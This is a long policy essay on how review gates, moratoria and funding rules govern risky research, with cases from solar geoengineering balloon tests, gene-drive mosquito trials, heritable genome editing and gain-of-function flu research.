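In Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to send a balloon with propellers to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, where it would release between 100 grams and two kilograms of particles of a material such as calcium carbonate. The balloon would then have flown back through the plume, about a kilometre long, to measure how the particles behaved and how they changed the chemistry of the air.

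No funder imposed a gate on SCoPEx. Harvard created an advisory committee in 2019, about five years after scientists first proposed the experiment. According to McLaren and Corry, it did so on the research team's own initiative. A separate search committee helped set up the advisory committee, an arrangement meant to keep it independent of the team, according to the Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance*. The advisory committee's formal role, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, was to "provide guidance", which Harvard could have ignored.

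The committee gained much more power when the team decided to fly from Sweden. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a base near Kiruna, would have tested only the balloon's steering, power and communications, and released nothing. But Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* called a recommendation to proceed from the committee "a basic prerequisite for the flight". Because this state-owned company was to launch the balloon, the flight could not go ahead without a recommendation from Harvard's advisers, even if they raised no objection.

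Nobody had asked the Saami, the region's Indigenous people, about the flight. In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to object. According to the University of Eastern Finland, the council feared termination shock and weaker efforts to cut emissions, and criticised the lack of dialogue. On 31 March the company announced that it would not fly. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the committee had also called for the flight to be postponed until people in Sweden could discuss the research. The researchers accepted this. The committee planned a "listening-based engagement activity", in words quoted by The Harvard Crimson, and expected a delay until 2022.

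It is unclear whether the gate or the protest stopped the flight. Goering (2021) reports that advocacy groups credited pressure from the Saami and environmentalists, and the company might have withdrawn regardless of what the committee said. Better consultation might not have satisfied the opponents. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* argues that no amount of community engagement can resolve the technology's fundamental risks.

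Harvard announced in March 2024 that SCoPEx had been cancelled, before it had ever flown. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) attributes the decision to the research team. According to Scientific American, Keutsch told reporters that it was time to pursue other research and that he could use the instrument for work unrelated to SRM. The committee therefore never decided whether the team could release two kilograms of particles.

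Supporters and opponents of the research both now cite SCoPEx as proof that governance cannot work for small experiments. Supporters conclude that ordinary scientific oversight is enough, and opponents conclude that the research should not happen. Talati, who co-chaired its advisory committee, rejects both conclusions in the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*. In *Science* in 2024, committee members argued that having standard or centralised rules in place beforehand would reduce the tensions they had experienced (*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*). A committee that has to invent its procedures while a launch date approaches will probably consult people late.

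### Testing modified mosquitoes in phases

Gates are better established in the testing of genetically modified mosquitoes, which scientists hope will reduce malaria. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for it in 2014 and revised it in 2021. It has four phases:

1. Researchers study the mosquitoes in the laboratory, including in cages large enough to hold a population.
2. They run confined trials, either in outdoor enclosures or at a geographically isolated site.
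3. They release mosquitoes in the open, beginning at a few sites and expanding in steps, and measure the effect on mosquitoes and on disease.
4. If a government adopts the method, health agencies keep monitoring its safety and effectiveness.

Between phases, regulators and ethics committees decide whether the evidence justifies continuing. Unlike the SPICE panel, they are working towards a use that most people would welcome. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so people also die when reviewers are too cautious.

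Target Malaria, a research consortium funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), followed this approach in Burkina Faso. It planned to work with three kinds of modified mosquito in turn. In 2019 it released the first kind, about 6,400 sterile males, near the village of Bana. Because they were sterile, they couldn't pass on the modification. The second kind is fertile but fathers mostly sons. This can shrink a population, since only females bite and lay eggs, but the modification gradually disappears unless people release more of these mosquitoes. The third kind would carry a gene drive.

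### Why a gene drive has no small trial

A mosquito normally passes on a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a population even if it harms the insects that carry it. In a 2018 laboratory experiment at Imperial College London, a drive that made females sterile wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within seven to eleven generations.

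In the simplest case the drive copies itself perfectly, does no harm to its carriers, and the mosquitoes mate at random. An offspring then lacks the drive only if both of the gene copies that it inherits come from the part of the population's gene pool without the drive. If q₀ is the drive's initial share of the gene copies and qₙ its share after n generations, then:

1 − qₙ = (1 − q₀)^(2ⁿ)

| Generation | Large release | Release a hundred times smaller |
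|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The smaller release reaches the same point about seven generations later. A malaria mosquito can complete a generation in a few weeks, so making the release a hundred times smaller delays the outcome by only some months. Real drives spread less neatly, because they harm their carriers and some mosquitoes evolve resistance. But the calculation still shows that the size of a release is a poor predictor of the size of its effect, which is why thresholds like Parson and Keith's would not work here.

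A gene drive also keeps spreading after researchers stop releasing it, whereas sprayed particles fall out of the air and a modification that is not self-spreading fades. Researchers could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but this would leave another modification in the wild population.

The WHO's confined phase is hard to carry out. Researchers cannot learn from an enclosure how a gene drive spreads across a landscape, and an island is isolated only if mosquitoes seldom leave it. Scientists who hung nets from balloons in Mali caught malaria mosquitoes up to 290 metres above the ground, and estimated that the wind could carry them as far as 300 kilometres in a night. The first open release may therefore be the last real chance to decide whether to deploy the drive. Villagers at the site can consent for themselves but not for people across a border, whom mosquitoes carrying the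 drive may reach a few years later.

Engineers can restore some control by designing gene drives that need a large release to spread, or that lose their effect after several generations. Regulators could then permit a self-limiting version first, although they would learn less from it about how a fully self-spreading drive behaves.

### Burkina Faso in 2025

On 11 August 2025 Target Malaria released its second kind of mosquito, the fertile males without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. The consortium said that the national regulators had approved the release and the community had agreed to it. Local campaign groups had opposed the project for years. Within days the military government suspended the project, and on 22 August officials announced that all Target Malaria's activities in the country would end and ordered its samples destroyed. They did not report that the mosquitoes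 had harmed anyone.

The project had passed its review gates, but a government that was not bound by them stopped it anyway. This is some evidence against the idea that momentum carries research towards use regardless of objections, since the project had more than a decade of work and a great deal of foreign money behind it. But it isn't evidence of good review, because officials published no assessment that another country could learn from, and a government able to end a trial overnight could approve a gene drive just as quickly.

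Target Malaria's teams in Ghana and Uganda continued their research and had not released any modified mosquitoes. In December 2025 a separate group reported in *Nature* that mosquitoes it had bred in a Tanzanian laboratory blocked malaria parasites taken from infected children. The modification can spread like a gene drive only when the insects also carry a second genetic component, so the researchers could test the mosquitoes without creating a strain that spreads by itself. By the end of 2025 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild.

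### Public consent and less open research

The SRM tests failed over public consent and the purpose of the work rather than physical danger. People who think the gates worked see this as the intended result. The SPICE panel's last three questions were about these issues, and the team had not answered them. Jane Long, of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought the cancellation would make the scientists more credible. Cancelling the SPICE test also meant little loss to science. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the balloon an optional extra to more important work.

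Bodansky and Parker take the opposite view of SCoPEx, which they counted as the sixth outdoor experiment on solar methods and thought entirely mundane. If scientists who publish their plans and invite scrutiny cannot fly an empty balloon, others will learn to avoid scrutiny. McLaren and Corry describe two earlier experiments in which researchers largely ignored the social questions. A Russian team sprayed aerosols from a helicopter in 2009, and an American team studied artificial ship tracks over the Pacific in 2011. Both experiments went ahead, and the little criticism they received came mainly afterwards and from other scientists.

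In April 2024, weeks after Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They had told the public almost nothing beforehand, which let them start the experiment but also helped to end it. City officials halted the test, and the council refused to let it resume, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk.

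It is harder to show that gates pushed the work into private companies. Make Sunsets and Stardust both appeared after the Swedish flight was called off, but their founders were not scientists who had been rejected at a gate, and Stardust's investors want a product that no public funder was offering to fund. The gates may have helped the companies indirectly by leaving governments with fewer independent measurements.

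The SRM gates show that reviewers can hold up a project that its scientists want to continue, but not that the reviewers could tell a good experiment from a bad one, because neither SPICE nor SCoPEx ever received a final answer. ARIA's oversight committee has gone further by recommending an outdoor experiment, with conditions. Neither the SPICE panel nor Harvard's committee had said in advance how much public support would be enough, or who could give it. A funder could settle this before the first review by naming the communities to consult, stating what would count as a refusal, and requiring a reasoned decision by a fixed date. The project could still be stopped by default if no answer came, but the reviewers would have to explain why.

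Each review gate applies to only one step, so Lin proposes a continuing assessment of the whole research programme, which would cover lock-in, moral hazard and the risk of conflict as well as physical harm. Pathogen experiments are harder to review because the step that reviewers are asked to approve may itself create the danger.

### Rival teams

Reviewers at a gate depend heavily on what the researchers tell them. Callies recommends rival teams, a blue team to develop the technology and a red team to find its faults, which would give reviewers a second source of information. In SAI research, the blue team might design a particle and a schedule of flights, and the red team might search for the climate conditions in which that plan would most damage the monsoon.

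A red team that looks for faults in the blue team's work would help with Jamieson's worry that the people who understand a technology best are usually its advocates. It would also ease the incentive problem Currie describes, because a scientist could build a career on finding faults. The funder would have to pay the red team properly and let it publish without the blue team's permission.

The red team would still depend on the programme. If its members found a fatal flaw, both teams could lose their funding, so they might prefer to find flaws that call for further study. A funder could reduce this temptation by guaranteeing the red team's salaries for a few years after any cancellation.

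Rival teams may also bring deployment closer, because the blue team will fix many of the faults that the red team finds, leaving a better system with fewer technical objections to it. But a red team of climate scientists has no special ability to judge whether a government has the right to alter other countries' weather, and a plan that survived its criticism might look more acceptable than it was. The funder could include lawyers, political scientists and people from the countries most at risk, and ask them to challenge the case for using the technology as well as the design.

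## Moratoria on use, on research, and on both

A moratorium suspends a whole class of activity, whoever pays for it, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. This makes it broader than a review gate, which applies to one project, or funding terms, which apply to one funder's money. In principle, a moratorium could keep other people from using what ARIA's teams learn, which ARIA cannot do itself.

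Five features determine how a moratorium works: the activity it covers, its exceptions, its duration, the condition for lifting it, and who may lift it. People argue mostly about the first two, but the other three determine which side must later persuade governments to act. Supporters of a moratorium that expires after five years must persuade governments to renew it, whereas a single government can prolong a moratorium that lasts until every government agrees to end it.

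When the International Whaling Commission adopted its moratorium in 1982, it promised to reassess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. The moratorium is still in force, and changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes, so a little over a quarter can block any change.

### The 2010 decision on biodiversity

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which include almost every country except the United States, adopted guidance that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place. This guidance is the best-known moratorium on geoengineering, though it may not actually qualify as one. CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text.

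The guidance covers technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or increase the uptake of carbon from the atmosphere on a large scale and that may affect biodiversity. It exempts small-scale scientific studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and have assessed the environmental impacts beforehand. It has no end date but is meant to last until there is an adequate scientific basis for geoengineering and people have properly considered the risks, and it applies in the absence of effective global regulation. The parties did not say who would judge whether any of this had happened.

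Compliance was also voluntary. The parties invited governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider the guidance, so a government that considered it carefully and then rejected it would have done everything the parties asked.

The scope is also narrower than it first appears. An experiment that releases a kilogram of particles is not large-scale and would hardly affect biodiversity, so it may not count as geoengineering. If it does, researchers have to show that they are working in a controlled setting. A laboratory clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether a balloon flight does.

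In 2012 the parties reaffirmed the guidance and noted that no single approach was yet effective, safe and affordable. In 2016 they observed that very few governments had reported acting on it, and called for more research across disciplines, according to InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*. In 2024, in Cali, Colombia, they reaffirmed the guidance again and urged parties to ensure its implementation, as CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) records. "Urges" is stronger than "invites", but it applied to guidance that governments had only been invited to consider. Delegates in Cali also agreed on the need to better understand how geoengineering affects marine life, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024).

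People describe the text very differently. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, writes that it discourages large-scale geoengineering. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, calls it a moratorium. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition with similar aims, asked governments at the Antalya climate summit in November 2026 to uphold a de facto moratorium on "all climate geoengineering approaches", which does not allow for the research exception.

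The exaggeration may lead an official who believes there is a moratorium to refuse a permit for an experiment that the 2010 text would have allowed. It is less likely to restrain someone determined to go ahead. Fuhr (2017), in *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering*, calls the decision a de facto moratorium but also a soft ban with little enforcement, and wants something stronger. A reply posted beneath Fuhr's article points out that governments had already tried non-binding decisions on ocean fertilisation. Private projects continued, so the parties to the London Protocol drafted the binding amendment that has still not entered into force.

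### The Non-Use Agreement

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement goes much further. A group of academics proposed it in an open letter in January 2022. It asks governments to make five commitments:

- to stop their funding agencies from supporting the development of the technology
- to ban outdoor experiments
- to refuse patents
- not to deploy the technology, even if somebody else develops it
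- to oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions.

Despite the agreement's name, only its fourth commitment is about use. The others are meant to prevent anyone from reaching that stage. The open letter says the agreement would not prohibit climate or atmospheric research as such, so a scientist could still study volcanic eruptions with public money. It is less clear whether a public funder could pay for a modelling study that compares schedules for releasing particles, since such a study both improves understanding and helps to design a deployment.

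The proposal sets no end date or condition for lifting the restrictions. This is because its supporters' main objection is that existing international institutions could not govern planetary cooling fairly or effectively, and better climate models would not resolve that objection.

The commitment on patents would also affect private companies. Stardust's investors, for example, would have less reason to fund a particle that competitors could copy. But a company that is denied a patent can keep its invention secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether it is safe.

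No government has to follow these commitments, because there is no treaty. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, a group led by African countries proposed a ban on all SRM, while Switzerland proposed an expert group to study its risks and opportunities. Both proposals failed, according to *Managing the Security Risks of Geoengineering* (Sikorsky and Ellison, 2025).

### The European advisers and the American states

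In December 2024 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using SRM to offset warming. The advisers would let research continue under ethical rules and wanted experts to reassess the evidence every five to ten years. A regular review makes it harder for governments to forget about a moratorium, but the advisers didn't say what finding should end it. The Commission doesn't have to follow their advice.

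Several American states have banned geoengineering and set penalties for it, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Florida's law prohibits releasing any substance or apparatus into the air for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and public airports must report aircraft equipped for such work. The law has no exception for research and no end date.

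Whether a release breaks Florida's law depends on its purpose, which produces odd results. Make Sunsets would clearly break the law by launching a balloon there, because it sells cooling. A chemist who released a kilogram of particles to see how they react with ozone might not break it, because the chemist would not be trying to affect the temperature. A team that sprayed sea salt to see whether it brightened a cloud probably would break it. Few researchers would risk prison to learn how a court would interpret the law.

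Sikorsky and Ellison note that the wave of state legislation mixes real proposals to cool the planet with conspiracy theories about chemtrails, chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray in secret. The bans do little to address the fear of SAI itself. Stratospheric winds spread particles around the world, so a government could cool Florida without releasing anything over it.

### Heritable genome editing

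Heritable genome editing is the best available test of a moratorium that covers use and exempts research. It changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child and that child's descendants may inherit the change. For more than a decade, many countries have allowed scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory but not to start pregnancies with them.

In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers approved of laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. They wanted the question revisited regularly, but did not say who would decide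 whether these conditions had been met.

The second condition, broad agreement, lasted about 14 months. In February 2017 the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, after much more research and under strict oversight. They recommended continuing public discussion but did not require broad agreement before trials began.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but fertility clinics already had a reliable way to prevent a father from passing it on. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and they may have affected only some of the girls' cells.

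He Jiankui's work plainly did not meet the National Academies' criteria, though he claimed it did. It also broke Chinese rules dating from 2003, and investigators found that he had forged his ethical approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

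Several American scientists had known something of his plans. Some had tried to talk him out of them, but they had no obvious body to report him to. The World Health Organization later recommended a confidential way to report such work.

Scientists drew opposite conclusions from the scandal. The organisers of a second summit, which opened in Hong Kong two days after the news broke, condemned He's experiment but also called for a responsible pathway towards clinical trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. They suggested that it last perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. After that, each country could decide for itself to go ahead, provided it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, evaluated the case openly, and found broad agreement among its own people.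 No government adopted the plan as a whole.

National laws became stricter. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A 2020 survey found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used a clause in its annual spending law to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to start such a pregnancy, which in practice prevents clinical trials. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft bill, but members restored it within weeks.

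A third international summit concluded in 2023 that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium. Later that year an American company called Preventive nevertheless announced that it had raised about $30 million in private funding to study embryo editing. It says it will not move to pregnancies unless its research shows that the method is safe. At the start of 2026 the three children born from embryos edited by He Jiankui were still the only publicly known cases.

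| Measure | Activity covered | Exceptions | Duration | Condition for lifting | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD decision, 2010 | Large-scale geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Small-scale studies in a controlled setting | No end date | Adequate science and consideration of risks; effective global regulation | Nobody named; the parties could change it |
| Non-Use Agreement, proposed 2022 | Use, outdoor experiments, public funding for development, patents, international acceptance | General climate research | No end date | None | The governments that joined |
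| European advisers, 2024 | Using SRM to offset warming | Research under ethical rules | Review every five to ten years | None stated | EU institutions and governments |
| Florida's law, 2025 | Releases meant to alter temperature, weather, climate or sunlight | None for research | No end date | None | The state legislature |
| Summit statement on genome editing, 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Laboratory research | Regular review | Safety and broad agreement in society | Nobody named |
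| US spending clause, since 2015 | FDA consideration of such pregnancies | Laboratory research | One year at a time | None | Congress, by not renewing it |
| *Nature* proposal, 2019 | All clinical use | Laboratory research | Perhaps five years | Notice, consultation, evaluation and national agreement | Each country for itself |

### Gilman's ten conditions

Gilman, in *Hazy Ideas*, argues for an international moratorium on deploying SRM that would also encourage research. Small outdoor experiments could go ahead if they had impact assessments, public consultation and independent oversight. He sets out ten conditions for reconsidering the moratorium, which he does not want to be permanent. If the conditions were met, a global reassessment would follow, and governments could still decide against deployment.

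All ten conditions must be met. They include warming of more than 2.0 to 2.5 degrees for five to ten years in a row, even though countries have made the deepest feasible emissions cuts, in line with the 1.5-degree target. More than a quarter of the world's people must be suffering severe shortages of food and water. Scientists must have over 90 per cent confidence in their account of SRM's regional and global effects. Governments must have ratified a framework with powers over deployment, liability and compensation.

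These conditions are very hard to satisfy together. If countries had made cuts that deep, warming would probably not have reached 2.5 degrees, unless the climate proved much more sensitive than scientists expect. A reader of Gilman's essay argues that if the world split into rival blocs and one kept burning fossil fuels, the condition on emissions would never be met, however bad the damage became. The condition on scientific confidence conflicts with Robock's argument that nobody can learn the full regional effects of SAI without deploying it.

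Gilman's moratorium might never meet its own conditions for ending. Governments would find it easy to keep while the climate was tolerable, but would be tempted to break it if a quarter of humanity were going hungry and the framework was still unratified. It would be more credible in an emergency if it had fewer conditions and a named body to judge them.

Genome editing supports Gilman's general idea more than it supports his particular conditions. Since 2015 many laboratories have edited human embryos, and apart from He's group none is known to have started a pregnancy. The research also strengthened the case for restraint when three laboratories reported in 2020 that cutting the DNA of human embryos often caused large unintended changes, including the loss of big pieces of chromosomes. If scientists had stopped all embryo research in 2015, regulators would have known less about this danger.

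The loosening of the conditions in 2017 is another reason to favour a formal agreement, which one country's academies could not have rewritten. But a formal agreement would probably not have stopped He Jiankui, who was already breaking his own country's rules and was willing to forge documents.

### A norm instead of a treaty

Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception* agrees with Gilman that research is needed and deployment is premature, but rejects a negotiated moratorium. It mainly argues that a moratorium's supporters want incompatible things. Some hope to prevent SRM permanently and discourage research on it. Others want to delay deployment until there are good rules for it. A third group wants to reassure the public so that research can go ahead.

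People with different aims could all sign a petition for a moratorium, but they would disagree about nearly every feature in the table. Those who want to prevent SRM would make the moratorium as hard to lift as possible. Those who want room for research would prefer a short fixed term and generous exceptions. Governments that want to keep the option of deployment would ask for weak terms or refuse to join.

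Gilman thinks many sceptics are confused because they call a moratorium both impossible to enforce and impossible to undo. Both complaints could be true, since a cautious government might feel bound for decades by an agreement that a reckless one had never signed. Just Security warns of this, and cites the whaling moratorium and the CBD decision as examples of restraints that people came to treat as stricter than their terms.

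It also warns that a ban on deployment could make the research look disreputable and push some of it out of public view. Some evidence suggests that opposition can have this effect. After the Swedish balloon flight was called off, David Keith said that if his team tried again, "we won't be open in the same way" (quoted by Sikorsky and Ellison). But no moratorium stopped that flight, so scientists may become secretive even without one.

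The article proposes a norm that deployment is premature. Governments, funders and researchers could each adopt it without waiting for a treaty. They could register experiments in advance, publish the results, and promise not to exceed a stated quantity of material or degree of forcing, much as Parson and Keith's thresholds would require. They would not yet have to agree on when deployment might become acceptable. The article concedes that a norm would not stop an irresponsible state, but argues that a moratorium would not stop one either.

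The 2015 statement on genome editing was a norm of this kind, and He Jiankui broke it within three years. Its vagueness made things worse, because calling a use premature implies that it will eventually be acceptable, and an ambitious scientist may persuade himself that it already is. The statement also included no guidance for colleagues who learned that somebody was about to break the norm. People who prefer norms for SRM could agree on a place to report suspected violations and promise in advance to deny funding and publication to anyone who commits them.

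Britain's regulation of genome editing also weakens the claim that a legal ban on use must discourage research. British law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, yet in 2016 the fertility regulator licensed a London laboratory to edit embryos for research. The researchers knew what they were allowed to do, and the regulator could inspect their work. Embryo research may have been easier to protect because Britain already had a regulator that licensed it, and no comparable body exists for SRM.

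A ban on use is not always hard to lift. The same British law once prohibited pregnancies in which doctors had replaced an embryo's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose an exception. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, Parliament approved one in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born after the procedure. The change took years, but everybody knew who could make it. An international moratorium would be harder to lift because many governments would have to agree, but its drafters could still specify which body can lift it and what vote is required.

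### Banning the research as well

Supporters of the Non-Use Agreement would expect both Gilman's moratorium and the Just Security norm to fail, because they think people cannot keep research separate from use for long. Fuhr, who wants a ban on outdoor tests as well as deployment, shares Robock's doubts about how much anyone can learn before deployment. If Fuhr and Robock are right, outdoor experiments produce less knowledge to justify the momentum they create toward deployment.

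He Jiankui's experiment is a good example for those who want to ban research as well as use. He used methods that other scientists had published for legitimate reasons, and because editing embryos in the laboratory was permitted, he had a plausible explanation for his work until very late. A ban that also covered laboratory research would have made it riskier for him to practise the technique and easier for colleagues to see that something was wrong.

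But a ban on embryo research would not have removed the technique. Biologists developed the editing tool, CRISPR, from a bacterial defence system, and doctors now use it to treat sickle cell disease in ways that don't affect patients' children. Scientists would have kept improving it for such treatments. Embryo research has also continued since 2018 without further known births, which contradicts the strongest form of the claim that research leads to use. Preventive may change that, because a company financed to develop embryo editing has more reason to seek permission for pregnancies than a university laboratory studying why embryos fail to develop.

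A ban on patents might even have removed a useful restraint. The Broad Institute, an American research centre that owns important CRISPR patents, has used its licences to forbid companies from editing the human germline. It could not have done this without the patents. A licence cannot stop someone who ignores it, but a company seeking investors and regulatory approval would find that hard to do.

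Restricting research can also make a ban on use harder to enforce. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which ARIA funded, treats research, technology development and use as separate acts. It argues that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to enable deployment or deter it. It also says independent monitoring of the atmosphere is useful to every side. A government that joined the Non-Use Agreement would need scientists who could recognise an illicit release of particles and trace its source.

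The case for restricting research is stronger for SAI engineering than it was for CRISPR. Better gene-editing tools have many uses in medicine, so a ban on developing them would have deprived patients of major benefits. An aircraft nozzle designed to spread particles in the stratosphere has few uses apart from SAI. Governments could suspend work on such equipment along with deployment and still pay for climate models, volcano studies and monitoring. This would sacrifice less knowledge than the Non-Use Agreement would, while slowing the work that does most to make deployment easier. But Bodansky and Parker's warning about untested technology would still apply.

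## Dual-use biology, where the experiment itself can be the danger

If a government funds SAI research and dislikes the results, it can refuse to deploy SAI, and the research will have done little direct harm. But a virologist who makes a flu virus more contagious has already created something dangerous, even though nobody intends to release it. ARIA's approach of funding research but not deployment would achieve little here, because few people object to the intended uses.

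The fear of a slippery slope therefore takes two other forms. Each modest experiment may set a precedent for a more dangerous one, and published results may help somebody build a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose would permit the scientist's work and forbid the attacker's, but both could rely on the same journal article.

In 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces the deliberate making of dangerous viruses to that work and recalls that the controversy soon passed. Wain-Hobson is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter controls. In 2011 two teams did similar work with bird flu, although nobody can show that the 2005 work made these experiments more likely.

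Much of the effort to control such research has come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and he put the experiment off.

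In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses. The group had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. Researchers would match their precautions to the estimated risk, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They would postpone a few experiments that no existing laboratory could contain safely. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on these ideas, which were binding on the scientists it funded.

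The guidelines did not bind companies, though many followed them voluntarily. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, then passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to everyone in the city, including private firms.

Asilomar had two advantages over most later pauses. Few laboratories had begun the work, and everybody knew which meeting would reconsider the moratorium. But scientists were writing rules for their own research, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons. The rules made accidents less likely but could not stop a government from misusing the methods.

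NIH relaxed its guidelines as experience accumulated, and they are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, is a draft policy that would replace them. It would cover all biological hazards, not just recombinant DNA, and reduce the requirements for low-risk work.

### The bird flu experiments

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the altered viruses might have spread among people too.

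The dispute began over whether to publish the papers in full. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials could not quickly find a way to share those details with only the people who needed them, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full. The board reversed its advice the following March after seeing revised papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence for his paper, and both papers had appeared by June.

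By then the viruses existed, and the scientists had described their results to colleagues. The board could only advise journals on what to print. A funder could have asked earlier whether the experiments were worth doing.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work on how H5N1 might spread among mammals. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers ended it themselves, but scientists with US funding had to wait a little longer for the government's conditions. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two documents that the US government released the month after the pause ended, with new policies for research on H5N1 and other pathogens and toxins. Officials would now consider the danger of the H5N1 experiments before funding them.

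Scientists still disagreed widely about how great the danger was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory doing such work for a year would have between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the pandemic killed ten million people, that would amount to 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

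Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in a billion years, so the two estimates differed by a factor of at least 100,000. He multiplied the effects of several precautions, such as sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff, to get this figure. Multiplying them is valid only if the precautions fail independently. A careless or dishonest worker might defeat several at once, which makes Fouchier's figure very hard to believe. But the higher estimate also drew on accidents in laboratories with weaker precautions than his.

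### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, one laboratory sent another a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at NIH. None involved an enhanced virus, but the accidents made it harder to argue that containment was reliable.

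On 17 October the White House announced a pause in funding for new research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or more contagious among mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten, which left eight on influenza and three on MERS. Some of the MERS work was meant to give scientists an animal in which to test treatments, and people were dying of MERS at the time. The exemptions suggest that officials had drawn the category too broadly or had not looked closely at individual projects before stopping them.

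During the pause, the government commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages. In 2016 its biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed further oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when its parent body, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a new review framework.

### Two review frameworks

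Under the 2017 framework, NIH staff referred worrying proposals to a panel of HHS officials, who advised on whether to fund them. The framework covered work expected to produce an enhanced pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

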